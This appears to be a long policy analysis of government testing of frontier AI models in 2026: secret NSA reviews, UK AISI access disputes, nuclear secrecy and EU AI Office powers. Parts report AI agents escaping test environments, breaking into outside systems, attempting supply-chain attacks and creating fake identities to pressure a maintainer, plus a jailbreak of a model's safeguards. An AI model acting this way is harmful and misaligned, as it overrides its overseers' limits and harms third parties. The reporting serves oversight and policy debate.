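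The executive order then moved the decision itself. It lists the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, among the bodies to be consulted, and does not mention CAISI, which was then part of NIST. In August the White House was still deciding what role NIST and CISA would have in the evaluations. Three of CAISI's senior staff were reportedly to start answering to White House officials in October, and since then the civilian and security sides have become harder to tell apart.

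The change leaves other countries without an obvious contact. UK AISI and the EU AI Office belong to the same international network as CAISI and can discuss test methods with it, whereas the NSA usually works with other signals-intelligence agencies. Britain has such an agency, which belongs to the Five Eyes, but the European Commission does not. The AI Office would therefore have to request NSA results through a member state, which may not be allowed to share them.

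Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum that directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA, which judges whether a model is dangerous in cyberattacks, is therefore also likely to use it. A foreign government would want to know who inside the agency keeps the two roles separate.

### What CAISI publishes about Chinese and American models

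CAISI has written most openly about models from China. In September 2025 it published a long comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones, covering performance, security and censorship. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published joint results on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names one of the tests, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete attack. A chart shows Kimi K3's success rate next to those of other models, with 95% confidence intervals. A foreign reader can therefore see what the testers measured, how the model compared with others and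 how much of the difference might be chance.

The American and British institutes published similar detail on two American models in late 2024. Britain has published the fullest government results on the cyber abilities of the leading American models of 2026. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run.

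Access explains this difference better than the danger of publishing attack methods does. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement and owes the developer no confidentiality, but it tests unreleased American models on terms that protect the company. The danger explains less because a test that shows how to get a working attack out of Kimi K3 is at least as useful to criminals as one on Astra, since they can download Kimi K3 and remove its safeguards. Rivalry probably also plays a part. The American government gains little by publicising what its own companies' models can do in an attack, and gains something if foreign customers read about a Chinese competitor's weaknesses.

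Even if each report on a Chinese model is accurate, a government that sees detailed findings about Chinese models and none about American ones cannot tell how the American models would have done on the same tests. The British signature on the Kimi K3 results does not help with that. CAISI could reduce the doubt with little extra work by also running its public tests on released American models and publishing the scores in the same form, since it already uses American models for comparison.

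### Nuclear knowledge as the strictest case

Cyber tests are secret because officials decided to classify them, and officials can reverse that decision, whereas nuclear secrecy rests on a statute. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave it its present definition in the Act of 1954. It includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the uranium and plutonium used in them, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when the government formally removes it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the Act covers it from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not an official has marked it as classified. How far this rule can bind private persons is disputed.

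To test whether a model could help a foreign engineer with a weapon design, a tester needs questions that separate real knowledge from plausible talk. She also needs the correct answers, which are Restricted Data. A correct answer from the model may be Restricted Data too, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. The tester's mark on that answer may also be Restricted Data, because a physicist in a weapons programme with three candidate designs from the open literature would learn a great deal from being told which one works.

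The tests therefore have to take place inside facilities cleared for nuclear secrets, and a clearance for other classified information is not enough on its own to see the test records. The developer's engineers may be unable to read their model's output. In that case they depend on the government for the result, much as a foreign regulator would, although they know how the model was built and can adjust it.

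The Act allows the United States to give Restricted Data to another country only under a special agreement. Weapon design information can be shared only if that country has also made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. Britain has had such an agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement, since 1958, and in 2024 the two governments removed the need to renew its main provisions. NATO members receive some nuclear information for defence planning under other arrangements, but these do not give Germany or Canada the access to weapon design information that Britain can get.

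It isn't publicly known whether the two governments use the 1958 agreement for AI tests. The agreement's purposes include defence planning and judging what potential enemies can do, and a test of whether a model would speed up a foreign weapons programme could plausibly fit these purposes. The information would still go to Britain's defence ministry and its weapons laboratory, and UK AISI would have no automatic right to it. Britain would also need American consent to forward it to the European Commission.

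Secrecy is the main obstacle to recognizing foreign assessments of nuclear knowledge, and better test methods would not remove it. It may be a less serious problem than it is for cyberattack, because a would-be nuclear state still needs uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply, while a cyberattack may need only a laptop and a network connection. A foreign government therefore takes a smaller risk by accepting an unexplained verdict on nuclear knowledge.

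### What "not a covered frontier model" tells a foreign regulator

If a South Korean regulator asked an American developer about the cyber risk of its new model, the developer might reply that the model is not a covered frontier model. The regulator would then have a verdict from an agency with some of the best cyber attackers in the world. But it would not know what the agency asked the model to do, how well the model did, or how well it had to do to be covered. There is no equivalent of the public certification reports issued under the Common Criteria.

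The table compares this with UK AISI's December report on its simulated network, Zero Energy, as described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| What the regulator might ask | UK AISI on Zero Energy | "Not a covered frontier model" |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model have to do? | Take administrative control of the research section of a company network | Classified |
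| What counted as success? | Recovering the scrambled form of one administrator's password | Unpublished threshold |
| How did it do? | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did | Below the threshold, by an unknown margin |
| How much effort did it take? | For GPT-6.2 Astra, a median of 15.4 hours and $168 | Unknown |
| Were safeguards on? | No | Unknown |
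| What was wrong with the test? | No human defenders, one Windows protection switched off, and a router fault that gave the models a better start than intended | Unknown |

The last row may be the most useful to a regulator. UK AISI admitted that its network was small, had no real users and did not resemble most companies' systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the design, warned readers against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. These caveats let a regulator decide how far to discount the finding, whereas a regulator given only a verdict has to accept it whole or set it aside.

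The statement that a model has not been designated could also be true for several reasons. The NSA may have tested the model and found it below the threshold. The developer may never have asked for a determination, since the framework is voluntary. Or the model may be an open one, which the framework reportedly leaves out. The regulator should at least ask whether the NSA made a determination and on which version, though the developer may not be free to answer.

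American agencies published a similar verdict on 2 December, about a discovery. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes a joint statement by the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA, which confirmed that developers had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems, which was probably sensible because naming them would tell attackers where to look. But a foreign banking supervisor cannot tell from the statement whether banks in her country use the affected cryptography, and has to trust the Americans' view of what is urgent.

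### Reasons for the secrecy

Anyone who obtained the NSA's test tasks could use them to train or select a model for attacks, and Campus Technology accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable for this reason. Publication would also contaminate the test. Although Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, she adds that a public benchmark would let adversaries work out which attacks the American government can and cannot detect.

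The column in Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. It argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a language model as safe, but that the framework's main use is to give the government advance notice of what is coming, which is worth keeping private. If this is right, other governments should not expect the programme to tell them whether a model is safe. It would give one country early warning, and that country's allies would learn roughly as much as it chose to share.

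These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the detailed results. They are weaker reasons to hide the threshold, although a developer who knew it exactly might tune a model to stay just below it. They hardly apply to the rest of the framework, such as which agency does what, how long a review takes, how a company can contest a decision or which companies take part. UK AISI's report shows that a government can describe a demanding cyber test in some detail without revealing the attacks. Whether the NSA could do the same depends on how much its tasks rely on flaws and techniques that it still uses, which outsiders can't know.

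### Objections and proposed remedies

In their U.S. Senate letter of 3 August, the five senators accepted that the government may have had real security concerns. They requested an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked for the public standards for restricting a model, the officials responsible, and the criteria for telling an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could submit evidence and appeal. They want a statute in the longer term.

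One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee. A statement from his office calls the standards "opaque" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). If a senator who oversees the intelligence agencies finds the standards opaque, the problem is probably not only that outsiders lack clearances.

The senators also raised the concern that allies may doubt American models will be available when they need them and turn to Chinese ones. They asked what the administration would do to avoid cutting off users in partner countries. The letter does not ask the administration to share its assessments with those countries.

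The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and a coalition of groups from left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework itself, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September and lists the advocacy group Protect Democracy among the critics. In October, two Democratic senators wrote to officials about the industry's influence on the text, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

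Hickok criticizes the order's oversight. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She thinks this secrecy damages foreign trust in the United States as well as trust at home. A regular summary that included how many models were reviewed and how many were designated would partly address her objection and give foreign governments a first idea of how strict the threshold is.

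In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes publishing the threshold while keeping the tests classified. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. A company could look up the key length at which its encryption product needed a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because anyone can check a product's key length, whereas a developer can only find out whether its model can take over a hardened network by testing it. De Mooy also suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, which would tell developers whether to expect a review. A threshold in plain words would still let the South Korean regulator judge whether "below" means harmless or only less capable than a state's own hackers.

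The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, leaving nobody to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff experienced in this work, and they do not depend on developers for funding. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

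This would bring the process closer to the Common Criteria, where the NSA's validation body checks the work of separate laboratories. It would make errors less likely without revealing any tasks, which is a considerable advantage over proposals that depend on disclosure. But the centres work under contract to the American government, mostly the Defense Department, so a foreign government would have good reason to be reassured by them if it doubts the NSA's competence, but not if it suspects the United States of treating its own companies leniently or keeping a useful attack to itself.

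## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

A government that cannot see the evidence behind an American safety assessment can still run its own tests if it can get the model. Britain was unusually well placed to do this because several American developers gave UK AISI their models before release. In September 2026 part of that access stopped, reportedly because the White House wanted Britain to wait. In October a British minister announced that the institute had the latest models again. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, and press reports have mixed up the Anthropic models involved.

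Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to a limited group because it was very good at finding software flaws. In June the company released one new model in two forms: Fable 5, a public version with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber-defenders. In September it did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The names are easy to confuse, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

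| Model | Release in 2026 | First users | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | A limited group of companies and institutions | Had tested it by 15 April |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | The public | Before release |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected cyber-defenders | Was testing it in late July |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | The public | Open to any customer |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Selected American organisations | None at release |

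### The June export restrictions

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the order covered all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments, so British testers presumably lost access along with everyone else. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed that the department sent the letter.

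Anthropic said that UK AISI, the American government and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both "Mythos" and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). "Mythos" could have meant either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

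Anthropic explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, and that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This account comes from the company under restriction, and the government has not published its own.

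On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. In a second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported.

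Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations. Although the legal restriction had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for foreign partners. It also promised American agencies expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. UK AISI had Mythos 5 by late July, in a configuration that was not on sale, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

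There was no agreed measure of how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs to use them, and how easily others can find them. The proposal resembles the points scale for rating attacks on smartcards. With such a scale in June, British and American testers could at least have compared their judgements of the jailbreak, although Lutnick would still have been free to act on his own.

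### The release of Mythos 5.1

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it said publicly that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the first users as vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

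By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that UK AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the FT's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Unnamed British officials told the FT they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

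The claim of a "first" needs some qualification, and IT Pro's narrower version, that Anthropic had not left the institute out before, is safer. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Outsiders also cannot compile a full record, because the British government does not say which models the institute has received. The minister Kanishka Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities" in a parliamentary answer of March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

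The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave official confirmation in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had complained on 7 September, in a letter headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that his committee had been waiting since July for a meeting with the institute. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He did not explain why, but if he was right, Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

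De Zoete also pointed out that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Cabinet Office said the same on the record and called Astra OpenAI's most powerful model. The test took place at about the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. In AISI's evaluation, published on 28 September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Britain therefore still had access to at least OpenAI's models in September.

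### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber defence, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, the White House did not reply, and no named American official has confirmed the request.

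The senior official explained that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

It is less clear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The other reports describe a request about new models in general. Kelly's reading can be correct only if the officials approached the companies before the launch, because a later request could not have prevented testing before release.

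The British government played the matter down, saying that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had been at the United Nations that week proposing Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and its institute as a leader in AI safety.

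### The October reversal and Gemini 4 Argon

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal therefore has no more official confirmation from the American side than the request did.

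Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, gave the British government's account the following day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the government had worked for weeks with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, citing the published text, reports that the talks took place at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan chose the word "retain" carefully, and The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

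Narayan named one model that the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google released Argon to a restricted group on 30 September while keeping it from the public. The institute could therefore test a leading American model before the public could use it, but this does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI had resumed sharing their models, or that the institute had received Argon before its first outside users.

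On 13 October Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of Argon's safety work. Its longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent external testing and another on such testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On 1 December UK AISI reported tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated company network. The institute tested the model without safeguards, a form ordinary customers do not get, so OpenAI, at least, was giving it special access to a newer model than the Astra it had tested in September.

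### Competing explanations for the delay

The American official's explanation was that American defenders use a powerful model first, to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and allies get it afterwards. This order makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws. The explanation also fits the case of Astra, which OpenAI had submitted to the American review and UK AISI still tested before its release.

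The explanation fits Mythos 5.1 less well. Private American organisations had been using the model for more than three weeks when Politico published its story, so the government had evidently decided that people outside government could have it. If Britain must wait for American systems to be repaired, which may take much longer than testing a model, the wait has no obvious end, because large organisations never finish making repairs. The June executive order allows up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners, but it sets no waiting time for foreign testers.

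American officials could also have worried about security at the British institute. During a UK AISI test in late July, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. On 1 October, the institute described improvements to its test security and acknowledged that work remained. However, the official quoted by Politico did not mention this incident, and tests run for American companies had also gone wrong that summer.

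Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, saw the Mythos 5.1 decision as an attempt to protect the American lead in AI, which he thinks Washington increasingly treats as a security asset. He called the news "just the start of what is to come" and wrote that a British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". If Washington does treat its lead that way, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

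The nationality rule in June and the phrase "because they're American companies" both support McBride. The October reversal and Astra count against the stronger version of his view. A government determined to keep its best technology from Britain would probably not have let the institute examine OpenAI's most powerful model. Britain also has no major developer that could benefit from what the institute learns, although its intelligence agencies might. However, McBride's prediction covers two years, so a few weeks of restored access cannot refute it.

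A purely commercial decision by Anthropic seems less likely. The company had benefited from British testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with data on its safeguards, and changed its defences in response to their findings. But Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason not to annoy Washington. The June order had shut down its best products for every customer, weeks after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Politico, in the Greek version by Enikos.gr, *ΗΠΑ*, said the companies had to choose between withholding models from the institute and risking White House displeasure. Anthropic may well have made the choice itself under that pressure.

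Others blamed British policy. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. Trump had also dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" the same week Burnham called for a single set of global principles. These quarrels may have made the administration less willing to help, but they do not explain why Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from organisations in every other country. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, also had to use the older Mythos 5.

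The official reason probably explains why the delay began, and a preference for American users explains why it had no stated end. Without a time limit, the waiting country could not easily distinguish the delay from a refusal. State secrets seem to have played little part, since none of the reported reasons was that the models or their test results were classified. Secrecy about the policy itself mattered more. Because the administration had not published its August framework, British officials could not cite a rule entitling them to the model after a certain time, and outsiders could not check whether the policy described to Politico existed.

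### Testing without the model

Suppose the American government had told Britain in mid-September that Mythos 5.1 posed no unusual danger to hospitals. UK AISI could not have checked this directly because it did not have access to Mythos 5.1. It could have bought access to Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), and attacked its safeguards. But if Fable 5.1 had refused to help with an attack, the testers would not have learned whether the underlying model was capable of helping. To find out, they needed Mythos 5.1, which had fewer safeguards.

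Skilled staff and a large budget do not solve this problem. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of the proposal for four audit levels, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the decision excluded the tester with more capacity, and Americans lost a chance to learn of weaknesses their own institute might miss. Later access would only partly make up for this loss, because developers can fix faults more easily before release.

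UK AISI's agreements are with the developers, and the American government is not a party to them. An unpublished request from Washington, without a new export order, was apparently enough to interrupt them. This would also have affected any third country that relied on UK AISI's verdicts. Canada, for example, could have trusted the British testers completely and still had no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1.

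Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, which would strengthen the institute's claim to access models like Fable 5.1. It would help much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. It also could not release a company from an American export order. The strongest protection would be a written commitment by the American government to allow the institute access to each model within a fixed number of days.

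### How long the restored access may last

If Britain has such a commitment, neither government has published it. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would hold, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models (NDTV Profit). He credited the result to conversations between ministers and executives. The participants can change their minds or leave their posts, and the Commerce Department can still issue another order like the one in June.

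The December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are the best evidence that access has lasted, but they concern only one company, and OpenAI had shared Astra with the institute even in September. A better test would be a model from Anthropic or OpenAI that is clearly ahead of its rivals at cyberattacks, since American officials have the most reason to keep such a model within the United States for a while. Britain will probably keep its access to ordinary new models as long as relations with Washington stay good. It would be unwise to plan on getting the next Mythos before American companies do, or even soon after.

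## The EU AI Office and access to American models

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview under a voluntary agreement. The EU AI Office had only held talks with the company, although from August it would be able to fine Anthropic for refusing access to a model. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received a Mythos model, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. Despite its legal powers, the Office has so far obtained less evidence about American models than Britain has through voluntary cooperation.

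### A regulator without an intelligence service

The Office is part of the European Commission and acts for 27 member states. Under the EU treaties, those states keep sole responsibility for national security, and the Union has no service that gathers secret intelligence. UK AISI can ask Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to review the design of a test, and CAISI can consult the NSA. The Office would have to ask a national agency, such as Germany's BSI, which may refuse or limit how the Office uses the answer.

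Article 2 of the AI Act repeats the treaty rule by leaving the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model on sale to the public therefore stays within the Act even if an army also uses it. According to *AI Act Redline* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American company cannot avoid these rules by arguing that the US government regards its model as a security asset, because the treaty rule protects only the powers of EU member states.

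### The power to demand documents and models

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

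If the documents are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the source code, the computers that host the model and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it). The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so a national agency could lend the Office a sensitive test with less fear that the provider would read the tasks.

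The Commission may have trouble finding experts to use this access. When it appoints one, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced testers have worked for or with developers. The rule may steer the Commission towards more independent but less experienced people, though it does not automatically exclude those testers.

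Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. On a plain reading, the provision therefore excludes the two institutes whose evidence the Office would most like to compare with its own, though a lawyer might argue for a broader reading.

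### External evaluators and redactions in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail on testing to the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways.

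Signatories must let independent evaluators assess their most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe or when it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The company gives them deep access, including to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

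These conditions don't exclude foreign government institutes, so a company could probably count a test by UK AISI towards this duty. The principles in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also spare companies from repeating assessments that remain appropriate to a model's risks. But a company has to give the Office its evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so it could meet part of its duty with a test whose report the Office never sees.

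The Code is stricter about what the company itself reports. A signatory must send the Office a model report by the time it releases the model, with test results, random samples of inputs and outputs, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It may prepare a public summary that omits details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Office gets the full report, except for anything the company must remove under national security laws that apply to it.

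The secrecy laws that allow a company to withhold information under the Code need not be European. If the American government classified part of a test, OpenAI could leave that part out of its report to the Office and still comply with the Code. This is the clearest case in the European rules of another state's secrecy taking priority over the Office's claim to evidence. Article 91 contains no such exception, so the Commission could still demand the omitted information, and OpenAI would then have to disobey either the Commission or the American government.

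### How EU bodies got access in 2026

In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, and that BSI had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in regular contact with the company under the Code but did not say whether they had discussed Mythos. On 6 May the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that talks had taken place but had not led to access.

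A few days later OpenAI made its own offer. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for the company, wrote to the Commission about a new model that could find and exploit software flaws, apparently a version of GPT-5.5. He presented the offer as help for Europe in defending its institutions and utilities. OpenAI presumably also saw an advantage in being helpful while Brussels was complaining about its main rival. Despite its headline, LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes only an offer and continuing talks.

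At the end of May, Anthropic decided to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for Mythos, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Negotiations over the terms took more than three months. The American export order of 12 June interrupted them, since no foreign national could use Mythos 5 for over two weeks. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a think-tank commentary of 17 June, already listed ENISA among the organisations with access to Mythos, but the Commission confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence.

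| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Had tested it by 15 April | Talks only in April and early May |
| Mythos 5 | Was testing it in late July | ENISA, by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | ENISA, about a week after release |
| Mythos 5.1 | None at release | None by 10 September |

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* calls ENISA's tests one of the first clear examples of the system that the AI Act was meant to create. That seems generous. ENISA had no legal claim to Mythos 5 and received it by agreement, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA got. The agency can learn a lot about the model's abilities by using it to look for flaws in European systems, and it can share what it learns with the Office, since it already supports the Commission department that the Office belongs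 to. But judging whether Anthropic has met its legal duties would require different tests and access to the company's documents.

The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for regular access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, which they wanted ready by the end of 2026.

### The first information requests and the dispute over models under test

The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he may well have seen one of the requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models on the market.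 A second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

In October the Office turned to specific incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers objected that the Act did not cover these tests.

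Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. If OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when the agent escaped, then on one reading the company did not yet have any duties under the Act for that model.

The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and that the agents reached real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins. The Commission has a stronger case where a company was testing a model it had already released. Its guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market if, for example, that use is essential to providing a product or service in the EU. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to run its European services might therefore be covered.

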